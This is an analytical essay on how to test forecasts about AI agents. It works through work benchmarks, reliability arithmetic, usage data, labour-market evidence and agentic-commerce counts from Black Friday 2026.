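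The project's better argument is that AI companies have to adopt AI first. They face little regulation, know the technology well and can use a new model the day it is ready. If agents automate AI research there, the models that reach hospitals and insurers could be far more reliable than the ones those institutions now distrust. The project also expects superintelligence to help remove obstacles such as slow bureaucracies. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed supports the first part of this argument, but nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligence would help remove such obstacles.

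The two sides also disagree about how much real-world practice AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly developers could expand trials. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently AI learns from data, and that efficiency could improve. This is a good answer about learning to drive, but even a very good new driver needs a licence and insurance, and an agent may need something similar for each kind of work.

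theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. If developers can pay people to record themselves doing any task and then train on the recordings, no task seems permanently safe from automation. But this would settle only what AI can do. A court can require a human signature however good the agent is, and recordings of ordinary work contain few of the rare situations where an unreviewed mistake does the most harm.

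### What the two sides predict for 2027

In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote together, says that AI might match experts on nearly all the main benchmarks of the time by 2027 or 2028. None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, agents still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. So neither result would help much in deciding which group is right.

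They also expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems by October 2026. If mathematics counts as science, both sides were too cautious.

The two sides now disagree more about 2027, mainly because Lifland and colleagues have moved their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to that year. Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict one, and in September 2025 they thought AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They predicted that the world in 2027 would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". The other side can't be confident of that if it thinks AI may well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

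These are the answers that each view seems to imply for some possible signs:

| Sign by the end of 2027 | Fast adoption | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the ceiling of most benchmarks from 2025 | Very likely | Likely |
| A leading AI company runs most of its research without human researchers | About even | Very unlikely |
| Large companies outside the AI industry let agents make costly decisions unreviewed | Fairly likely | Unlikely |
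| Agents cause a clear change in national employment or productivity | Possible | Very unlikely |

The second sign distinguishes the views best, but the company might keep it secret. Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely, and gives the sign a 50% chance of appearing if the fast view is right and 5% if the other is. Learning that the sign had appeared would raise the probability of the fast view to 91%, and learning that it hadn't would lower it to 34%. If the company would publish such a result only half the time, hearing no announcement would lower the probability only to about 43%.

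Even a public announcement might not settle the argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. But he also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. To test that claim, a forecaster needs the third sign and will probably have to wait until after 2027.

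Narayanan and Kapoor have made one quite specific prediction about capability, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction has no deadline, but anyone can add one and test AI against these forecasters.

### A template, applied to three claims

A usable prediction about agents needs eight parts, which fit into two sentences:

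> By [date], [actor] will [action] with [degree of human approval], reaching [threshold] out of [denominator], according to [source]. If the source is missing or unclear, [fallback].

Company leaders' claims usually leave out several of them. In a blog post dated 6 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "In 2025, we may see the first AI agents join the workforce". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* quotes the sentence, but its summary changes "may" to "will". At a conference in May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei answered "2026" when asked when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear, according to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Anthropic's CEO Says The First Billion Dollar Company*. Eastern Eye reports that Amodei repeated the claim a year later, saying "We're actually on track", in a conversation that Anthropic's *A Conversation with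 Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026) dates to 6 May.

The third claim comes from Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 29 January, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. His claim describes the present, but the same wording often appears in forecasts.

| | Agents join the workforce | One-person billion-dollar company | AI writes the code |
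|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Ten employers with over 1,000 staff that don't sell AI | Any company | Anthropic |
| Action | Give an agent a recurring job, such as deciding refund requests, for three months | Reaches a $1 billion valuation with one worker | Adds AI-written code to its products |
| Human approval | Nobody checks a decision before it takes effect | The one worker may approve anything | Nobody reads the code before the company adds it |
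| Threshold | 80% at each employer | One worker, and $1 billion in a share sale to outside investors | 50% |
| Denominator | All cases in that job, including those the agent passes to people | Everyone paid to work for the company, including founders and contractors | All lines of code added in the final quarter |
| Date | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2027 |
| Source | Company accounts or an outside audit | Funding documents and payroll records | A securities filing or an outside audit |
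| Fallback | Three independent judges decide from public evidence | An independent accountant decides within six months | The question is void |

Altman's "may" is compatible with any outcome, so the sentence can't be wrong until someone attaches a probability to it. "Join the workforce" could also mean doing work that a person reviews, which is a much lower bar than the one in the table. A fair grader would write down both versions of the prediction before looking at the evidence and score them separately.

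Amodei's claim has a clear date and number, but it is about headcount. The founder could approve every payment and read every contract, so a "yes" wouldn't show that anyone trusts agents with money. Investors might also value a famous researcher's new company at $1 billion before it has a product. A second question about annual revenue would address this problem, but one remarkable company would still be very weak evidence of economic scale.

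Cherny's percentage depends on what is counted. Suppose AI makes 90 small changes to a program, of 10 lines each, and people make 10 large ones, of 300 lines each. AI has made 90% of the changes but written only 23% of the lines. If people read all the code before accepting it, the unreviewed share is zero. Cherny reported submitting 27 AI-written changes in one day, so a person was still involved at some point. A month later, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) carried the much stronger claim in its headline that software engineers "could go extinct this year". This extended a forecast about code to jobs, with no evidence for the steps in between.

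Some claims are too vague for the template. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that "AI agents are the new digital workforce." The claim has no date or threshold, so anyone scoring it would have to add them, and the score would mostly reflect those additions. When a leader does give a date, Todd's review of the previous 18 months suggests a rough correction, because what leaders expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months. Someone using a leader's six-month forecast could start with that range, then adjust it for the rung, since building a capable agent and getting permission to use it can take very different lengths of time.

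## Testing predictions about agents at paid work

To test a prediction that agents will do paid work, a forecaster needs a sample of that work and a judge who will reject poor output. Researchers have built several such tests, but the results differ so much that optimists and sceptics can each cite one that supports their view.

### Three tests of real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole freelance projects, such as making an animated advertisement or drawing a floor plan. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, collected individual work products from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research.

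| | Remote Labor Index (RLI) | GDPval | Epoch AI's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork | Work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience | 11 tasks (October 2026) from Epoch's own work |
| Judges | Three trained evaluators, by majority | Experts in the same occupation, who don't know which work is the AI's | Epoch's researchers |
| Success | A reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as the freelancer's | The expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | The work meets every requirement Epoch sets for an employee |
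| First result | 2.5% (2025) | 47.6% (2025) | AI failed every task (February 2026) |
| Later result | 41.3% (November 2026) | 83% (March 2026) | No model met the standard (November 2026) |

The freelance projects are the longest of these tasks. They took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The builders started with 550 projects and dropped those that were incomplete or below a professional standard. They also left out work that involves talking to clients or waiting months for a result, so the index doesn't cover tutoring or customer service.

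Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because they rejected almost everything the early agents produced. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement rates will be more informative now that evaluators accept a larger share of agents' work.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 achieved GDPval's early result of 47.6%, and OpenAI reported the 83% for its own GPT-5.4. Ties count in the AI's favour, so an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. More recent figures come from a separate version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), which rates models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess. In September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 1,853, which was 130 points above Fable 5. A 130-point lead means winning about 68% of comparisons,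 but it doesn't show how often an employer would accept the winner's work.

Epoch AI's trial began with *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents a few of his own tasks. The agents failed them all, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the trial. The best two of the six models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. On 17 November, Hong published results for newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard.

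With only 11 tasks, this is weaker evidence of inability than it seems, because an agent that could do 24% of such tasks would still fail all 11 about one time in 20. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks as agents master them keeps a test difficult, but the score can then stay near zero while AI takes over more of the job, so a forecaster should count the removed tasks as successes.

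### How fast the freelance score has risen

Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on the RLI by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier report, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1% because evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports the scores Anthropic published on 9 November: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

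Hinchcliffe puts the score's past doubling time at roughly three months and warns against projecting it to 2030. The score can't keep doubling, because two more doublings would take it from 41.3% to over 100%. The odds of success (the share of projects accepted divided by the share rejected) have no upper limit. They rose from 0.026 to 0.70 in a little over a year, doubling about every 2.6 months. A score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9, which is 3.7 doublings away. At the same pace, an agent would reach 90% around the end of August 2027.

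That date is a useful prediction to record because we will soon know whether it was right, but there are two reasons to expect a later one. First, part of the past rise came from better test conditions. The original test allowed $30 of computing per project, while the July test allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The July test also gave agents more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Developers can't repeat all of those improvements. Second, the remaining projects may require abilities that agents lack altogether, such as transcribing music or playing a game to test it.

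Whether using an agent saves money depends partly on the budget. Suppose a client lets an agent try each project first, at a cost of $150, and hires a freelancer at the average price of $633 if it fails. At a 15.8% success rate, the client saves an average of $100 in freelancers' fees per project, which is less than the $150 spent on the agent. At 41.3% the client saves $261 in fees, and the break-even rate is about 24%. The calculation assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects and that checking the work is free. But most attempts cost less than the $150 limit, and prices are falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the new model at $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text), compared with $10 for Fable 5.1.

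### Why the scores differ so much

The RLI's lower scores don't seem to be due to its longer tasks. METR found that agents do worse on longer software tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that they did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer, and perhaps slightly better. Agents finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, and failed at some things a professional does quickly.

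The kind of output probably matters more. Many RLI projects call for a video, a 3D model or a set of matching files, and agents have been weak at using the software that makes them. Among the early failures, 46% involved amateurish quality, 36% missing or unfinished parts, and 18% broken or wrong files, with some projects failing in several ways. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape.

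**Missing context** separates Epoch's tasks from the others. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) found that the tasks in both the RLI and GDPval were well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but do not think even very high scores would mean that AI could do a whole job. An employee often has to work out what the task is. At Epoch, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the organisation's graphics but still put far too much into a chart, whereas a human designer inferred the house style and made a simple one.

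Grading by parts can also make an agent look much closer to success than it is. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one. Its average score will be 95%, but it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. To meet all of them half the time, it would need a 96.6% chance on each. Epoch's 65% is an average of this kind, so it doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of Epoch's work. The easier requirements may also account for most of that score, since models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments.

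Judges also allow for errors differently. An expert comparing two documents can prefer the AI's even if both contain a mistake, because the standard is the professional's work, whereas an employer with a list of requirements would reject both. GDPval's method is the fairer comparison with people, who also make mistakes, while Epoch's better shows whether someone would have to check and repair the result. Ideally, testers would also submit work by ordinary employees for blind grading against the same list.

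A test that replaces human judges with an AI can get agents' success rates badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it matched the human verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Checking a 3D design means opening it in the right program and inspecting the shape, so an AI that can't do the work well often can't judge it either. Automated grades can show which of two agents is better, but a prediction with a threshold such as "50% of projects" should require human judges.

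Researchers also disagree about which occupations to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. Their 206 tasks cover fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leave out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. Their selection of fields is sensible for finding out where the best models are worth their price, but it is the wrong sample for forecasting AGI, which has to do the less lucrative work too.

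*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence on whether AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks or improves gradually on most tasks at once. Experienced workers made over 60,000 assessments of AI's results on more than 6,000 tasks, based on the US government's list of what each occupation does. The study found mainly gradual, widespread improvement. If that continues, forecasters should get some warning before AI can do most of an occupation's tasks. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, which leaves out much of the work where the RLI found sharp differences.

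### Reliability over many steps

A long job can go wrong at any point, so small error rates add up. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and the steps are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps right is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6%

The agent's chance of completing the job is very sensitive to its success rate per step. At 99.9% per step, it completes the job 90.5% of the time, and at 98% only 13%. Sceptics use this arithmetic to argue that agents will remain unable to do long jobs. The same arithmetic implies that a small improvement in that rate could make a long job practical quite suddenly.

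The calculation underestimates agents' chances at most work because it treats every error as final. Programmers often make mistakes, but they run the program, see that it fails and fix it. Suppose the agent makes an error on 1% of steps and corrects 90% of its errors before they do any damage. Only 0.1% of steps then end in a lasting error, and the chance of finishing the job rises from 36.6% to 90.5%. An agent that corrects most of its mistakes can therefore be more useful than one that makes half as many but corrects none, which would finish about 61% of the time.

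Errors also tend to cluster in certain jobs. Suppose an agent makes no errors in 90% of jobs but gets 10% of the steps wrong in the other 10%, perhaps because they involve unfamiliar software. Its average success rate per step is 99%. Multiplying that rate over 100 steps gives a completion rate of about 37%, but the agent actually completes about 90% of 100-step jobs, because its errors all fall in the other 10%. Running whole jobs is therefore a better way to estimate reliability on long jobs than multiplying an average taken from single steps.

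An agent can't correct an error it doesn't recognise. In Epoch's trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. More steps would only have built on the mistake. The Center for AI Safety likewise found that agents overrated their own work, and that an independent critic improved it. Some errors, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, can't be undone even if the agent notices at once.

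### How much people let agents do

Usage records can show whether people trust agents with longer jobs outside tests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to see how long it worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, so the change was confined to a small minority of uses.

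Running time is a poor measure of how much work an agent does alone, because better agents can be faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If users gave both models the same jobs, the newer one would work for shorter stretches even though it completed more of the jobs. A prediction about autonomy should specify what the agent finishes as well as how long it runs.

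Anthropic also measured how often users let Claude Code take every action without asking. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it around 750 times in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for trouble. Many presumably read the finished code as well, so work done with automatic approval can still be reviewed.

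These users may have been more trusting from the start, with people who distrusted the agent more likely to stop using it. Following the same people from their first session would show whether experience made them more trusting. The figures also come from programming, where tests catch many mistakes and the user can usually restore an earlier version, so they are weak evidence about what an accountant or a nurse would allow an agent to do.

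People used AI for 5.7% of work tasks across the economy at the end of 2025. Todd compares this with the 4% that most forecasters on the LEAP panel had expected, and thinks his own forecast of 12% by 2027 could still come true. The 5.7% covers any kind of assistance, from improving an email with a chatbot to handing a whole project to an agent, so it could double without any employer trusting an agent to work unchecked.

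Freelance platforms should show effects early, because clients can switch to an agent without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This would make sense if clients were using AI for simple jobs and hiring people for more complicated ones. But growth in AI-related projects doesn't show that freelancers as a whole are better off, since the work that AI replaced may never have appeared on the platform. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit if the public believes that AI and freelancers complement each other.

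### GDP, productivity and jobs

In October 2026, Todd observed that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. That is consistent with the small share of work that AI assists. If the 5.7% of tasks takes up 5.7% of working hours, and the gain in labour productivity is still about a quarter of that share, the total gain is about 1.4%. That is less than half a percentage point a year over the three years after ChatGPT appeared. Annual productivity growth in the United States has varied by several percentage points this decade, so a gain that small would be very hard to see.

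Spending on AI agents and chatbots is also small compared with the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. Even if every customer were American, that would be about 0.3% of US GDP. The value to customers could be several times what they pay, but much of it might not appear in GDP. For example, if a doctor finishes her notes an hour earlier and goes home, GDP doesn't count her extra free time.

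GDP can rise because of AI before agents do any useful work. Building data centres counts as investment even if the computers turn out not to be worth the money. Imported chips reduce this effect. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Strong growth during a construction boom is therefore poor evidence that agents have made workers more productive. Output per hour in companies that use AI but don't build it would be better evidence.

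Employment is harder to interpret because AI could reduce hiring for years without causing noticeable layoffs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for effects on employment in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using payroll records from millions of American workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, even after the researchers allowed for changes that affected a whole company. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing some junior employees, because they do more of the routine work that it can take over.

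The same year, however, the Budget Lab at Yale University found that the mix of occupations across the US economy had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared. Both findings can be right, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Neither covers the much stronger agents released during 2026.

The timing of the decline in junior white-collar jobs makes it difficult to blame AI for all of it. Hiring of young software developers began to fall in late 2022, when AI could do little of their work. Interest rates were rising steeply, and technology companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. US tax rules had also just made it more expensive to employ programmers. All of these would hit the occupations that AI affects most, so comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs doesn't remove their influence.

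For example, suppose employment falls by 6% in occupations exposed to AI and by 2% in the rest. AI may not have caused all of that four-point difference. If the exposed occupations are office jobs in industries that depend on borrowing, and employment in them fell three points further than in others the last time interest rates rose, only one point is left to attribute to AI. This estimate depends almost entirely on how similar the two periods were, which researchers can't establish from employment totals.

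Companies could provide a much clearer comparison by giving agents to randomly chosen offices several months before the others. Interest rates and old hiring mistakes would then affect both groups equally. Researchers could compare the two groups' hours, output, errors and new hires, and see whether the offices with agents still needed people to check the work.

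## Testing predictions about agents that buy, sell and run businesses

Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which an AI agent chooses, orders or pays on someone's behalf. In late 2026 it was growing extremely fast but still a tiny part of online shopping. Forecasters get far more data from shopping than from trials of office work, because payment companies record every order. Shopping also shows whether people trust agents with money.

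### What an agent needs before it can buy

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy running shoes for under $120 by Friday. The agent needs a way to pay, preferably one that doesn't reveal the shopper's card number, and the shop has to accept an order from an agent. If the shopper later disputes the payment, someone has to prove that the shopper agreed to it. Someone also has to bear the loss if the agent buys the wrong thing.

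The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in 2025, covers most of this with a fixed exchange of messages. A purchase through ChatGPT goes roughly like this:

1. The shopper describes the shoes and picks a pair from ChatGPT's suggestions.
2. ChatGPT sends the shop the product code and delivery address. The shop's system opens a checkout and returns the full price, say $98 for the shoes, $8 tax and $6 delivery.
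3. ChatGPT shows the total of $112, and the shopper approves it.
4. A payment company issues a token, a substitute for the card number that works only at this shop, only up to $112 and only for a short time.
5. ChatGPT passes the token to the shop, which checks the order for fraud, takes the payment and confirms the sale.
6. The shop delivers the shoes and handles any return, because it is still the legal seller.

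The approval in step 3 is also the proof of consent. An agent that buys while the shopper is asleep needs permission in advance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records this permission in a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy and for how much.

Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), an investor's paper from June, reports that OpenAI closed its checkout inside ChatGPT within six months and resumed sending shoppers to retailers' own sites. ChatGPT was placing orders through the protocol again by November, but most agents now buy without any protocol. Meta's Muse, which appeared in September, uses a shop's ordinary web pages as a person would, filling the basket and typing in the payment details.

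Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) tracks this change across the shops that use Forter, a fraud-prevention company. (BFCM is the four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday.) The share of agents' orders that went through shops' ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. By then, the total number of agents' orders had grown about 16-fold since the start of September. Orders through protocols therefore grew roughly fourfold, and orders through ordinary pages roughly 85-fold. Most of the growth came from agents that can buy from a shop even if it has done nothing to accommodate them.

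Nobody has settled who is liable when a shopper disputes a purchase made by an agent. When a shopper disputes a card payment, the bank can take the money back from the shop, which then has to show that the shopper authorised the purchase. This is harder if an agent made it. In late November, the shop-software company Shopify began to give its merchants more evidence for such disputes, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). According to a TechCrunch headline the same month, more banks were telling customers who use agents that they are on their own, even if someone hacks them. The State of AI Report's prediction of a card-network rule on liability is worth following because a clear rule could change how many people let agents pay.

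### Four quantities that headlines mix

| Quantity | What the AI does | What the shopper does |
|---|---|---|
| Visits referred by AI | Shows a link to a shop | Clicks it, and may or may not buy |
| Purchases advised by AI | Helps to choose the product | Orders and pays |
| Orders placed after approval | Fills in the order and pays | Approves the final order |
| Orders placed without approval | Chooses, orders and pays within limits agreed in advance | Finds out afterwards |

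The software company Adobe measures AI traffic to US retail sites by counting clicks on links. This traffic rose 805% on Black Friday 2025, according to Chain Store Age, and another 100% on Black Friday 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese commentary. That is about an 18-fold increase in two years. The Black Friday sales Adobe recorded grew only 11% in the second year, to $13.1 billion, so much of the new traffic probably came from people who would have shopped online anyway.

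Agents also visit online shops themselves, usually to browse. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) cites data from the security company HUMAN in which Muse made 72% of agents' daily requests to websites, and 84% of those requests were for product and search pages. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a fourfold monthly rise in agents' visits to shops on the commercetools platform. Visits don't measure sales, because an agent may compare 50 shops before buying one pair of shoes.

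It is already common for people to buy things with advice from AI. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, said AI and agents influenced $14.2 billion of online sales worldwide on Black Friday 2025, according to The Express Tribune. The US accounted for $3 billion of this, one-sixth of Salesforce's $18 billion total for the country. But "influence" can mean anything from a recommendation that decided the purchase to an answer about delivery times, and many buyers would have bought something similar without it.

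Forter counts only orders that an agent completed, from finding the product to paying for it. This is much closer to measuring autonomy, but it still combines orders that the shopper approved with orders that nobody approved. The shopper approved at least some of them. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) describes tools that let an agent in a web browser change the delivery address, apply a discount code and place the order once the shopper agrees. A count like Forter's is therefore an upper limit for testing predictions about unapproved purchases.

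### What forecasters predicted

MediaPost's *AI Agents Forecast To Drive $100B In Sales By Next Year* (2026), published on 5 October, reported the boldest short-range forecast. The forecast is easy to meet if "drive" includes advice, since Salesforce had expected agents to influence $73 billion of sales in a single week in November 2025. If it counts only orders that agents place, spending would have to grow enormously.

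Agents' spending through Stripe reached a rate of more than $1 billion a year during the Black Friday weekend, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). Reaching $100 billion in a year would take about a 100-fold increase. Stripe doesn't process every agent's payments, but even if it handled only a fifth of agents' spending, the total would have to grow 20-fold. Both estimates start from a rate measured in the busiest shopping week of the year.

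In October 2025, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that agents could "orchestrate" up to $1 trillion of US consumer retail revenue by 2030, and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. McKinsey didn't specify whether orchestrating a purchase means advising on it or placing it, so anyone scoring the forecast in 2030 would have to choose a definition.

The State of AI Report chose a better event to predict in its 2025 edition, which was that within a year a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from agentic checkout. Its editors planned to watch retailers' earnings calls for evidence. Companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors on those calls, so a figure given there would deserve more trust than one in a press release. But one retailer working closely with an AI company could pass 5% even if agents remained rare everywhere else.

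Payment firms have been more cautious about agentic commerce than their interests would suggest. In June, Karan Katyal, who runs agentic commerce at the payment company Adyen, placed it at 0.5 on a scale where 5 means buying through an agent is as ordinary as tapping a card. Katyal expected it to reach 1.5 a year later. PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026) calls this a tripling, but nobody has defined the points between 0 and 5, so the forecast can't be scored.

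### The counts from Black Friday 2026

Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Businesses on Stripe had processed more than $40 billion over the same four days in 2025, so agents accounted for about 0.05% of spending, or less if the total grew in 2026. The $40 billion may also be the wrong total to divide by, because agents can pay with Stripe's digital wallet, Link, and the $20 million may include purchases at shops that use another payment processor.

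The estimate of one order in 6,150 comes from the web consultant Slobodan Manic, whose *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) contrasts it with the majority of shoppers who used AI to choose what to buy. A simple calculation gives almost the same answer. At Forter's average of $218 per agent order, $20 million is about 92,000 orders. FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion* puts Stripe's 2025 total at 578 million transactions, so agents placed about one in 6,300. This calculation combines two companies' data from different years, so it is good evidence that the share was far below 1%, but it is too rough to distinguish one in 6,000 from one in 3,000.

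Adyen reportedly put agents' share of transactions at under 0.5%. It processed a record $49 billion over the weekend (Adyen, 2026), up from $43 billion a year earlier (Adyen, 2025). Adyen also handles payments in physical shops, where agents can't buy anything, so agents' share of all its payments would be lower than their share of its online payments.

Huxiu gives more exact figures for agents' share, 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of spending. Its summary credits them to Forter, but they don't fit Forter's data. They imply that agents spend about half as much per order as other buyers. On Forter's network, agents spend more than twice as much per order as people who buy directly ($218 compared with $98), so 0.4% of orders would be about 0.9% of spending. The two percentages probably come from another company with a different mix of sales, so combining them with Forter's growth figures would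 probably mix data from different shops.

Forter reported the largest increase, with agents' orders that week at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season as of 30 November, and 203 times in a later reading. Shopify reported only a 3.3-fold rise since the previous Black Friday, and Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More Than Last Black*, points out that nobody has put a dollar figure on these sales. The two growth figures differ 60-fold, which is too much for differences in customers alone to explain. The gap would make sense if Shopify's count includes people who clicked through from an AI chat and paid in the usual way, because there were already many of them in 2025.

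### How a 203-fold rise can leave a tiny share

The share of orders that agents place depends on where it started:

share now = share last year × growth in agents' orders ÷ growth in all orders

Suppose a group of shops had 10 million orders last year and agents placed 10 of them. This year agents place 2,030, which is 203 times as many. Forter's total sales grew 19%, so suppose orders did too, to 11.9 million. Agents then place 2,030 of the 11.9 million orders, or about one in 5,900.

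The same formula can be used to estimate the previous year's share. If agents placed 0.4% of orders in 2026 after a 203-fold rise, they placed about one in 43,000 in 2025. If they placed one in 6,150 in 2026, they placed about one in a million in 2025. Under either figure, hardly anyone was buying through an agent in 2025, so the growth rate mostly reflects the launch of the first products that let people do so.

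Stripe's data show the same effect. Agents' spending on Stripe reached 115 times its level on 1 September. If the higher level was a rate of $1 billion a year, agents were spending only about $24,000 a day across all of Stripe at the start of September, an amount that a few hundred shoppers could have spent.

The next prediction has to name the company whose count will be used to judge it. Suppose the question is whether agents will place 1% of online orders on Black Friday 2027. If their current share is 0.4%, it has to rise 2.5-fold, which seems likely. If it is one in 6,150 orders, it has to rise about 62-fold.

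Growth may also have slowed by late November. FinWave Japan reports that agents' spending on Stripe was already about 80 times its 1 September level by mid-November. On Black Friday it was 95% higher than on the previous Friday. If the 115-fold peak fell on Black Friday, spending on the previous Friday was only about 59 times the 1 September level, which is lower than in mid-November. This is weak evidence, because the multiples may be averages over several days and many people had booked their holiday travel by then. Orders in January and February, when there are no large sales, will be much better evidence of the underlying trend.

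### Ability, trust or permission

Agents' small share of purchases matters to an AGI forecast only if it is small because agents can't shop well. If they can shop well but people don't trust them or retailers block them, the small share is evidence about adoption.

Agents can clearly make some difficult purchases. Travel made up more than 40% of agents' spending on Stripe in early and mid-November, and the average travel order on Forter's network was $509. These orders show that agents can often book travel, but the figures leave out failed attempts, so they don't show whether agents book flights reliably. Both sides of the normal-technology debate thought agents might still be unable to do that at the end of 2029.

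Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Even fewer seem to be using agents to buy. If those 23% bought as much as everyone else and used agents for one purchase in ten, agents would place 2.3% of orders, at least five times the highest count. Most people who say they trust an agent apparently don't yet use one regularly, which isn't surprising when the leading product is three months old.

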